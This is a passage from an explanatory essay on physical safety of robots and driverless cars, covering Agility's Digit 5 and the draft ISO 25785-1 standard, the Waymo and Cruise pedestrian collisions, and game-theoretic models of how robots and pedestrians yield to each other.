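According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference that experts found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. So they grouped robots by whether they can fall when the power goes out. Four-legged robots that need active balancing and robots that balance on two wheels are covered, but a humanlike torso on a stable cart is not.

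ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, which Franklin called fast for this kind of work. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. The text is now a committee draft, so its requirements can still change. Agility has a leading role, so it is helping to write the rules for its own product, though many others must agree to them.

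Like the standard for factory arms, ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover household robots, or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. This first part covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on installing it for a particular job.

### Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The company expects to supply the first customers in the first half of 2027 and to make the robot generally available by the end of that year, before the standard is due. Customers have a practical reason to want the robot. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls.

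The company describes the new robot as "cooperatively safe", meaning that people and the robot can share a space at a safe distance without barriers. This is a weaker claim than it may seem. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, distinguished it in Tech Briefs from collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. Digit 5 is supposed to prevent contact altogether, whereas a factory arm with limited force may brush against a worker.

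The robot looks for people with cameras and depth sensors, which feed AI software running on a safety computer from the chip maker Nvidia. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, the robot slows down when somebody comes dangerously close. If the gap keeps shrinking, it stops, sits down or switches off its motors. It can also walk around people, and it uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do. A separate safety controller triggers the protective responses.

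Sitting gives a humanoid a new safe state, because once it has folded its legs and lowered its centre of mass, it has much less energy left to release and can switch off without toppling. But sitting down takes time. If it took two seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s would come 3.2 m closer in the meantime, so the robot would have to detect the worker from further away than that. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner, where its own cameras could not have given it much warning. This helps to explain why Agility is also adding safeguards outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics will supply a handheld stop control and systems that extend the robot's awareness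 beyond its own sensors.

Digit 5's safe state is simple, but deciding when to use it is demanding. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that the robot must first recognise that it is approaching a human and not a stone pillar. A factory arm can slow down for everything, but a humanoid that sat down for every pillar could not do its work. If it mistakes a person for a pillar, the safe state does not protect them. Agility acknowledges this kind of risk and says that developers must measure how often such AI fails and why, and keep monitoring it after deployment.

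Independent testers have so far approved only an older Digit at one site. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that the robot passed a field evaluation at a customer's warehouse, carried out by a laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator recognises. The company does not name the laboratory, and it says these evaluations apply only to the site where they are done. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists an onboard safety computer for the older robot with functions at level d, the usual default for factory arms.

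Digit 5 still has to be certified. Agility expects it to carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union rules. The company's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but earlier models did so behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how well a robot avoids people who can walk up to it.

For now, the claim that Digit 5 can safely share a floor with people is Agility's own. The chief executive told McKinsey that the company had solved the problem. Damion Shelton, Agility's co-founder, was more careful before a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026, saying that safety often lags behind technical ability and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). A good start would be data on how often Digit 5 detects people who are crouching, carrying boxes or partly hidden behind shelves.

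### Collapsing on the spot, or not falling at all

The German company Neura Robotics has tried to make the fall less dangerous. Its two-legged robot, the 4NE1, weighs 80 kg, the same as the robot in the worked example. When it detects a fault, such as a knee that no longer responds, it first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, according to the company's founder, David Reger.

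Collapsing this way releases about as much energy as toppling, but most of it should go into the robot's joints and the floor directly below. A bystander one metre away would be much safer, and the robot would not have to detect them. In this respect, Neura's method is closer to the argument for limits than Agility's is. It still depends on the robot detecting its own fault and on enough of its joints folding as planned. Reger's only evidence is a description of the design.

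If a robot sat down or collapsed while somebody was holding on to it, that person would probably fall too. Brooks points out that care robots would have to help old people stand, wash and get out of bed, and that people would lean on them for support. In that job, the only safe response to many faults is to stay standing.

A wheeled base avoids most of this. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in the base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall". This is plausible on a level floor. If a 100 kg robot holds a 10 kg box one metre in front of the middle of its base, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 10 × 1 / 110 = 0.09 m, well inside a base that extends 0.3 m in each direction. A ramp, a hard shove or sudden braking could still tip the robot over.

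Wheels make a robot less capable, since it cannot climb stairs or step over a hose. But cutting the power stops it without making it fall, and no software has to recognise a person or a fault first. Cobot, another maker of wheeled robots, also limits its robots to walking speed and a modest grip. Most warehouses and hospitals have flat floors, where legs seem to add too little to justify the extra danger.

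### Mishaps in public and what people expect

Two mishaps with humanoids spread widely online in 2026. One robot danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Mint's report does not give the cause of either incident, which could have been a software fault, an operator's mistake, or a routine that did not account for people nearby. Agility, a competitor, argues that companies whose robots bump into or strike people in demonstrations cannot have made safety a priority, but this does not explain what went wrong in either case.

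Both cases involved moving limbs, so a better way of falling would not obviously have prevented either, though a rope around the dance floor might have. ISO 25785-1 would not have applied, because both robots were performing in public.

Manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. This is mildly reassuring, but few of these robots have worked close to people so far, and Agility's were behind barriers. What companies know about accidents is also not the same as a public record of them.

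The kick also shows why a humanlike shape can itself be a hazard. A human dancer who can kick that well can also see a child and hold back, so an audience may assume that a dancing robot can do the same. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks argues that people who watch an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general competence, usually far too high. They assume it can do whatever else a person who performed that task could do. Bundy made much the same point about a medical program, but a robot with a face and two arms may invite the mistake more than a program on a screen does. Developers give humanoids a human form so that they can work in human spaces, and Brooks thinks that this form will lead people to expect them to be safe to be around.

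Brooks argues from experience and offers no experiment that separates the effect of a robot's shape from the effect of what it does. The reaction to Digit 5 is at least consistent with his argument. Tangermann wrote that the robot "cowers in apparent fear", while Türkiye Gazetesi explained that the movement was a programmed safety response. Somebody who sees fear in the movement may conclude that the robot is aware of them and will react every time, even when its cameras have missed them.

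Brooks proposes restricting where people use such systems. Warehouse operators can do that, and can also teach their workers that the robot may fall and may not have seen them. That training isn't possible in a restaurant, where the person near the robot may be a child who has just walked in.

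## Driverless cars and people who suddenly appear in the road

Driverless cars operate among people, many of them children, who have not been trained to be near them. The cars are far heavier and faster than factory arms, so their designers cannot make contact harmless by limiting its force. They have to prevent contact or, failing that, slow the car as much as possible first. In two collisions in California, a pedestrian appeared in front of a driverless taxi with almost no warning. One taxi reacted very quickly and hit a child gently. The other reacted late and hit a woman, then injured her further by following its standard procedure.

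### The girl in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, then turned left and drove up a side street with nobody on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes the collision that followed. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and hurried across the street behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

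Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's crash report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also gives 6 mph. Both figures come from the company. The NTSB gives the same initial speed but no impact speed.

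The car was within the speed limit when it hit the girl in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15-mph one. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that, according to police, she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days later. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the investigation concerns whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which depends on how it was driving before the girl appeared. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, among other questions, but the answers are blank in the published reply. The NTSB was still working on the probable cause in September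 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a separate NHTSA query about school buses.

### The human driver in Waymo's model

Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That figure comes from a computer model, and *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company used its older model, not the one it introduced in June 2026.

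Waymo (2026) calls its established model NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It represents a sober driver who is already looking in the right direction, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The model assumes that drivers constantly predict what will happen next and respond once events differ enough from the prediction. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) uses a machine-learned model of road users to quantify this surprise. One kind of measure reflects how unlikely an event seemed beforehand, and another reflects how much the event changes the driver's expectations. A simple version of the first is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the driver gave the event. If the driver thought there was a 1 in 8 chance that the car ahead would brake, its braking produces 3 bits of surprise. If the driver thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child would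 appear, the child's appearance produces about 10 bits.

NIEON estimates when a human would react, and a simulation can then calculate how fast the human's car would still be going at impact. In Waymo's comparison, the simulated human faces "this same situation", so the human is also driving at 17 mph when the girl appears. The comparison therefore tests who brakes sooner. It doesn't test whether a careful person would have been driving that fast past a queue of cars outside a school, which is close to what NHTSA is asking.

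Waymo's newer model, ReD, can represent a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids getting into it, as well as one who chooses between braking and swerving. It is therefore better suited to the Santa Monica case, provided that the simulation starts before the girl comes into view. However, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), the research behind ReD, covers three kinds of conflict, all with another vehicle rather than a child hidden behind an SUV. The other vehicle brakes in front, crosses over from the oncoming lane or fails to yield at an intersection.

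### A quarter of a second or seven miles an hour

A car that brakes steadily from speed v₀ to speed v₁ covers a distance of

d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a,

where a is its deceleration. Assume 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from 17 mph (7.60 m/s) to 6 mph (2.68 m/s) then takes 3.2 m, so the Waymo car's brakes must have taken hold about 3.2 m before it reached the girl. A car already down to 10 mph (4.47 m/s) stops in 1.25 m. It would have come to rest almost two metres short of her.

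In Waymo's simulation, the human slows only from 17 to 14 mph. By the formula, this takes 1.2 m, so the human begins to brake 2.0 m later than the Waymo car did, which is a delay of 0.26 s at 7.60 m/s. If both cars brake equally hard, this delay accounts for the machine's whole advantage. It matters a great deal to the child, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed and is more than five times as great at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

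The table compares the effect of that quarter of a second with the effect of speed. Each car starts 3.2 m from the girl and brakes at 8 m/s², either at once or 0.26 s later.

| Speed 3.2 m from the girl | Brakes at once | Brakes 0.26 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | stops in time | stops in time |
| 15 mph | stops in time | hits her at 11 mph |
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
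| 20 mph | hits her at 12 mph | hits her at 18 mph |
| 25 mph | hits her at 19 mph | hits her at 25 mph |

At 10 mph, even the slower-reacting driver avoids the collision that the faster-reacting car had at 17 mph. At the legal limit of 25 mph, the impact would still have been serious even with fast reactions. The table understates the danger of higher speeds, because faster cars would also have travelled further between the girl's appearance and when their brakes took hold.

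The result for prompt braking at 15 mph does not depend on the assumed deceleration. Steady braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would bring any car travelling below √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph to a standstill in the same distance. If the 15-mph zone had extended a little further up the street, the same car with the same software would probably have stopped, though with only about 35 cm to spare. Real braking is not perfectly steady, and Waymo's speeds are rounded, so that margin is too thin to rely on. The margin at 10 mph is much more comfortable. (A car that had driven more slowly all the way would also have been further back when the girl ran out, which might have helped or hurt.)

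A car needs only a map and a clock to follow a rule to drive at 10 mph near schools at drop-off time. Driving 200 m at that speed takes 18 seconds longer than at 17 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked for a broader restriction after Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. They wanted no Waymo rides at all during pickup and drop-off hours. That would have kept this car off the street, but it would also have removed any benefit to children if the human driver who replaced it reacted more slowly.

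### Slowing down for somebody who is not there yet

Fast reactions help only once the child is visible, however good the sensors are. A driver who slows down beside the queue before then is responding to the school, the time of day, the crossing guard and a line of stationary cars whose doors might open. None of these clues was hard to notice, and the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the same school.

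Designers can turn this kind of foresight into a worst-case bound like the ones that protect people from factory arms. Suppose somebody could step out at any moment at a distance d ahead, and the driver or computer needs a time t before the brakes take hold. The highest speed at which the car can still stop is

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t).

If d is 3 m and the deceleration is again 8 m/s², a computer that needs 0.2 s to react can safely drive at about 12 mph, while a human who needs 1.5 s can safely drive at only about 4 mph. Fast reactions therefore triple the safe speed beside a hidden pedestrian, though 17 mph is still too fast. Better sensing similarly let factory arms move faster under the same limits.

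A car that applied this bound beside every parked vehicle would crawl through most of a city, and some pedestrians would learn to take advantage of it. The designer has to decide where a hidden person is likely enough to justify the delay. This is an argument for capability, since a map of schools won't show a children's party or an ice-cream van. But the judgement can be fairly crude, because the car doesn't have to predict what any particular child will do, and it loses only a few seconds if it slows down for an ice-cream van with no customers.

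### How a Cruise car dragged a woman along the road

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a woman in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). His reading is less favourable to the company.

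| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the next one | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of an approaching Nissan | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
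| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 m further on | 0 |

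The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The car's software correctly predicted that the woman would be out of its lane by the time the car arrived, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in front of it. Koopman considers this a possible breach of California's road rules, which require drivers to take care, including by slowing down, when they approach somebody in a crosswalk. More generally, he warns that it is risky to accelerate based on confidence about what a pedestrian will do, because the extra speed leaves less time to react to surprises.

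At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 4.2 m to stop. The woman was 6.6 m away, so the car had 0.28 s to detect her and get the brakes working if it was to stop before hitting her. At 10 mph, it would have had about 1.2 s. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if its software had commanded braking at the moment she landed, but the software did so half a second later.

Exponent nevertheless thought that the collision might have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. People typically need 1.1 to 1.6 s to respond even to a hazard they expect. But some drivers who saw the Nissan hit her would have braked straight away, almost three seconds before she reached the Cruise car. The Cruise car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but it used those predictions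 only to check for conflicts with the car's own path. Exponent listed the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor, and this part of the case is good evidence for the argument for capability. According to Koopman, some Cruise employees called the demand to keep track of her through the crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

### When pulling over was the wrong routine

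The comparison with a human driver is very different after the impact. Cruise's consultants wrote that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. The car's software had also registered a collision. As a precaution, it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it did not need to recognise the woman as a pedestrian to respond properly.

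The car did need to know where the woman was, but its laser sensors could not detect most of the space just in front of the bumper, and only her raised leg was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact only made the software try to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to look for another.

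Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the definition doesn't require the risk to be minimal. Pulling over is sensible when a sensor fails in moving traffic, and Cruise had a further incentive to automate it because its stranded cars had blocked streets and drawn harsh criticism. With somebody under the car, though, the safe state was to stand still, and the car did so for a twentieth of a second before its routine moved it again.

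Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but it was already pulling over. Koopman's shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), observes that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for remote confirmation before moving after it hit a pedestrian. The car could have followed such a rule because it detected the collision and had a working connection. It would not have needed to work out which side was hit or to see underneath itself. The rule would sometimes leave a lane blocked after a minor bump.

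The car eventually stopped because of an equally simple check. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel no longer turned in step with the others, and the car's fault-monitoring system stopped it. No part of the software had recognised that a person was trapped. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

So a fixed routine did the additional harm, but the car chose that routine because of a mistaken judgement. Fixed rules can make up for weak perception only if they don't rely on it. A rule such as "after any impact, stay put until a person has looked" largely meets this condition, unlike "pull over unless the impact was frontal".

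### What the injury rates can show

Each collision is a single case, so neither shows how often driverless cars injure people. A clean record may also prove little. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before this accident, its first to injure a pedestrian. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, n miles without one are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3/n per mile. Five million miles without an injured pedestrian therefore could not rule out a rate of one such injury every 1.7 million miles. Koopman recounts that Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and justified keeping the fleet on the road partly by its overall record.

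Waymo reported much stronger figures in testimony to the US Senate. It said its cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers over the same distance, and a twelfth as many that injured a pedestrian. They also had a fifth as many crashes that caused any injury, and a fifth as many that set off an airbag.

Waymo sensibly counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This prevents it from explaining away collisions that a better driver would have avoided, and gives its cars credit for avoiding other people's mistakes. Comparing injuries is also fairer than comparing all crashes. According to Waymo's safety data page, 43% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and these usually left no more than dents and scratches. The company says nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have crashes that slight.

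Ratios are hard to interpret without the number of crashes behind them. Suppose human drivers would have injured 12 pedestrians over some distance and driverless cars injured one. Chance could produce that result even if the driverless cars were only about twice as safe. If the numbers were 60 and five, the ratio would be the same, but the cars would very probably be at least five times as safe. Death rates take longest to measure because human drivers in the United States are involved in only roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it had a lower death rate.

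Independent commentators are less convinced than Waymo. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answers its title question with "We Don't Know". That seems too sceptical about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates, given how large the reported differences are, but it is reasonable about deaths and about driverless cars in general. Cruise and Waymo both sold rides in driverless cars, yet nobody could have predicted from Waymo's record that a Cruise car would drive off with a woman underneath it.

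Cruise's conduct is also a reason to be careful with figures that a company compiles about itself. According to the Quinn Emanuel investigation, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October, yet nobody pointed it out at the first state and federal meetings. Cruise had intended to rely on a video to show it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. Nothing comparable has emerged about Waymo's injury figures, but outside researchers still need the underlying crash and mileage data to check them.

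Even perfectly reliable injury rates would not show whether capability or limits make Waymo's cars safe, because the cars combine the two. They perceive and react well, but they also drive only in areas and conditions Waymo has approved, and a computer never drives drunk or looks at a phone. A low injury rate is evidence that the combination works. To find out how much each part contributes, Waymo could replay its recorded encounters with pedestrians in simulation, with and without a speed cap beside schools and queues of stationary cars.

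## Pedestrians who dodge a robot or push in front of it

In both California collisions, the pedestrian had almost no time to respond to the car that hit her. Usually people see a vehicle or robot coming and adjust to what they expect it to do, so its controller has to predict those adjustments. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues reported in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) that researchers increasingly understood how to predict where a person will walk, but that models of how the person would respond to the vehicle's next move were still at an early stage.

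The second task is harder because people respond to what the robot does. When the robot acts on a correct forecast, their response alone can make that forecast wrong a second later.

### When both sides step the same way

Suppose a robot and a woman approach each other head-on in a corridor, and each picks a side at random. Half the time they move towards the same wall and have to try again. They fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. If they are closing at 2 m/s and each attempt takes 0.6 s, three failures bring them 3.6 m closer. If the robot had kept to its line, her first sidestep would have worked. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, point out that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two pushy ones, because they keep getting closer without settling who goes first.

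The room a pedestrian needs to dodge a machine depends largely on its speed. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, define an escape zone, in which a pedestrian can get clear without relying on the vehicle to do anything. The zone begins at the distance the vehicle travels while the person walks across its width. At 1.4 m/s, a person needs 1.3 s to cross the path of a car 1.8 m wide. A car moving at 30 km/h covers 10.7 m in that time, so anyone closer than that has to rely on it to brake. For a delivery robot 0.6 m wide moving at 1 m/s, the distance is 0.43 m. Each second the person takes to notice the machine adds 8.3 m for the car and 1 m for the robot.

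A slow robot on a fixed path can leave most of the dodging to people, who are good at it. This fails when someone has their back turned or uses a walking frame, so the robot still needs to be able to detect an obstacle and stop.

### Motion that people can read

*Predictable motion* is what a person would expect from a robot if they knew where it was going. *Goal-revealing motion* helps someone who doesn't know work it out early. A robot heading for the left of two doors moves predictably if it goes straight there. It reveals its goal sooner if it veers left earlier than it needs to, but the detour may puzzle anyone who already knew where it was going.

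People seem to read a vehicle's movement. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) cites research by Dey and Terken which found that eye contact with a driver plays little part in people's decisions to cross, and that the vehicle's movement matters more. It also cites a study that identified slowing early and stopping short as movements that signal a driver's intentions to pedestrians.

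Camara and her co-authors' own virtual-reality experiments support the same conclusion. In the first two, a car approached at 30 km/h and could slow to 15 km/h, and participants crossed ahead of it in 18 of 185 encounters. In the third, a smaller vehicle could slow to 4 km/h, and participants crossed first in 30 of 88. The researchers attribute the increase to the lower speed, but the vehicle and surroundings had also changed, and no experiment had more than 11 participants.

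None of this shows that a robot has fewer collisions if it reveals its goal early. Doing so also has a drawback, because when a car visibly slows down, cautious pedestrians can see that it is safe to cross, but pushy ones also learn that they can make it yield by pushing in front.

### A robot in a crowded canteen

The term *freezing robot problem* originally referred to what happens when a robot predicts each person's path separately and ignores the fact that people make room for one another (Trautman 2013, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*). In a dense enough crowd, every route looks blocked, so the robot stops or takes a long detour, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. More accurate forecasts don't solve this, because a robot that knows exactly where each person in a row of friends will step still finds its way blocked unless it also knows that they would part to let it through.

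Trautman tested this at lunchtime in a canteen at the California Institute of Technology, with a robot that moved at up to 0.3 m/s. He stopped the robot whenever a collision seemed imminent and counted that run as unsafe. When the robot's planner predicted no cooperation, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe. The robot often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls. The share of unsafe runs was 19%, out of 108, with a planner that predicted people and the robot would make room for each other.

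That comparison overstates the cooperative planner's advantage, because a larger share of its runs took place when the canteen was fairly empty. If it had faced the same mix of crowds as the other planner, with its unsafe rate at each crowd density unchanged, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. Cooperation would then have halved the rate of unsafe runs instead of cutting it by more than two-thirds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, both planners failed almost every time.

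Even halved, this is good evidence that capability helps: a robot that predicted how people would respond to it got into trouble less often. But most of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding dangerous detours, which a robot that keeps to a fixed path never makes. Trautman also tested a planner that drove straight ahead and changed only its speed. He found it inadequate in crowds of more than 0.55 people per square metre, so a fixed path is not enough at a busy lunch counter. With every planner, the last protection was a person who could command the robot to stop, and it moved slowly enough to halt almost instantly.

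### People who learn that it always stops

Later researchers use the same name for a problem with a different cause, in which people take advantage of the robot's rules instead of dodging the robot. If a robot always yields, people can learn to walk out in front of it whenever they like, and it may never get anywhere.

Driverless minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, stopped for any obstacle. After a few days, some pedestrians began stepping in front of them on purpose, sometimes just for fun, while commuters waited inside. Camara and colleagues put the rate at about once every three hours. Even if each incident had delayed a bus by a full minute, the bus would have lost only about 0.6% of its running time. At this rate the problem was a nuisance, though it might be much worse on a busier street.

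Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* attributes such boldness to pedestrians knowing that a driverless car will not be drunk or distracted. People push in because the road has become less dangerous for them. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist meeting a car at a zebra crossing. In the model, a driverless car always stops and the cyclist always rides on. When a human is driving, the cyclist rides on 6.3% of the time and the driver fails to stop 2.7% of the time, which gives one collision in about 590 encounters. Replacing half the human drivers with driverless cars would halve the collisions, even though cyclists would ride on more often.

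The result assumes that the driverless car can stop in time, which it can't if somebody steps out within its braking distance. It also assumes that the cyclist can tell which cars are driverless. Researchers writing in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International warn that mixing human and automated driving could cause more crashes during the transition, because the two behave inconsistently. Somebody who has learned to walk out in front of driverless cars may do the same to a human driver who is looking at a phone.

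### Sequential Chicken

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) proposed a way for a vehicle to avoid being exploited. Their model, *Sequential Chicken*, adapts the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same crossing point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). They cannot steer or talk to each other.

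Both players want to save time, and the model also measures the crash penalty in seconds. A penalty of 100 means that a player would accept a 100-second delay to avoid a crash that was otherwise certain.

Let y and x be the number of squares that the car and the pedestrian still have to cover, and v(y, x) the pair of results they can expect if both play as well as possible. Then

v(y, x) = value of [ v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2) ; v(y−2, x−1), v(y−2, x−2) ].

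The two entries before the semicolon apply if the car goes slow, and the two after it apply if the car goes fast. In each pair, the first entry applies if the pedestrian goes slow and the second if the pedestrian goes fast. Each entry is the value of a later game, so a computer starts from the possible endings and works backwards. The game ends when a player has got through, or when both players are at the crossing point or one square short of it, in which case the crash penalty applies. The danger area has to be two squares long because a fast move could jump over a single square.

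One decision shows how the solution works. The numbers here are illustrative and give the seconds the car loses, followed by the seconds the pedestrian loses.

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Car fast | 0, 2 | 100, 100 |

Suppose the pedestrian goes fast with probability q. The car then loses an average of (1 − q) + 2q = 1 + q seconds if it goes slow, and 100q if it goes fast. If either loss were lower, the car would do best to choose that option every time, and the pedestrian could take advantage of it. The two losses are equal when 1 + q = 100q, which gives q = 1/99. The table is symmetrical, so the car also goes fast one time in 99. They both go fast, and crash, once in 99 × 99 = 9,801 encounters.

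The game has two other solutions, in which one side always goes first and the other always gives way. If the car is the side that always gives way, the pedestrian loses nothing by going fast every time, and the car loses two seconds per encounter instead of about one. In the model, the car therefore keeps a small chance of not yielding as a credible threat. In the full game, both players become more likely to yield as they approach each other, but neither is ever quite certain to.

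### Twenty crossings in front of a slow vehicle

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reported the first trial of the model with a real vehicle. The vehicle carried one passenger and had a top speed of 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of normal walking pace. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. They had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly the vehicle's speed.

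Every half second, the controller checked whether the two paths were about to conflict. If they were, it chose between full and half speed at random, using the model's probabilities and a crash penalty of 100 seconds. The vehicle's standard safety software would have stopped for anyone in the way, so Soni and Fox had to hide the pedestrians from it. As a substitute safeguard, the passenger held down a handle that cut power to the motors when released. The volunteers knew that the passenger would abort a crossing if they were in danger, and that an aborted crossing would count as failed.

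The recordings contained 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflicts. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after a loss, which pushed the split towards 50/50, so it is weak evidence about ordinary streets. The trial also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so there is no way to tell how much time the threat saved.

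People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicted. In the last metre they nearly always yielded, whereas the model predicted they would only about half the time. The crash penalty that best fitted their behaviour was 3 seconds, compared with the 100 seconds used in the controller.

Nobody would accept a real collision to save three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the figure is so low because such a slow vehicle was unlikely to hurt anyone, people trusted the passenger to intervene, and the model also counts an uncomfortable near miss as a crash. Camara and Fox report a similar figure from an earlier laboratory experiment in which pairs of people walked towards each other. In virtual reality, however, people cared far more about avoiding a crash than about saving time. The penalty seems to depend heavily on the setting, which makes it difficult to design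 a controller that requires the value in advance.

The table above shows how much such a mistake could matter. With a penalty of 3 seconds, the equation becomes 1 + q = 3q, so people go fast half the time. Suppose a car's designers assume a penalty of 100 seconds and have it go fast once in 99 encounters. They would expect one crash in 9,801 encounters, but the actual rate would be one in 198.

The passenger had to make three emergency stops with the hand-held cutoff, and the vehicle hit nobody. All three volunteers said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. They exploited the cutoff much as the pranksters exploited the minibuses' brakes. It still kept the experiment safe while the software was designed to take risks, although it helped greatly that the vehicle barely moved.

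### Whether a robot may threaten people

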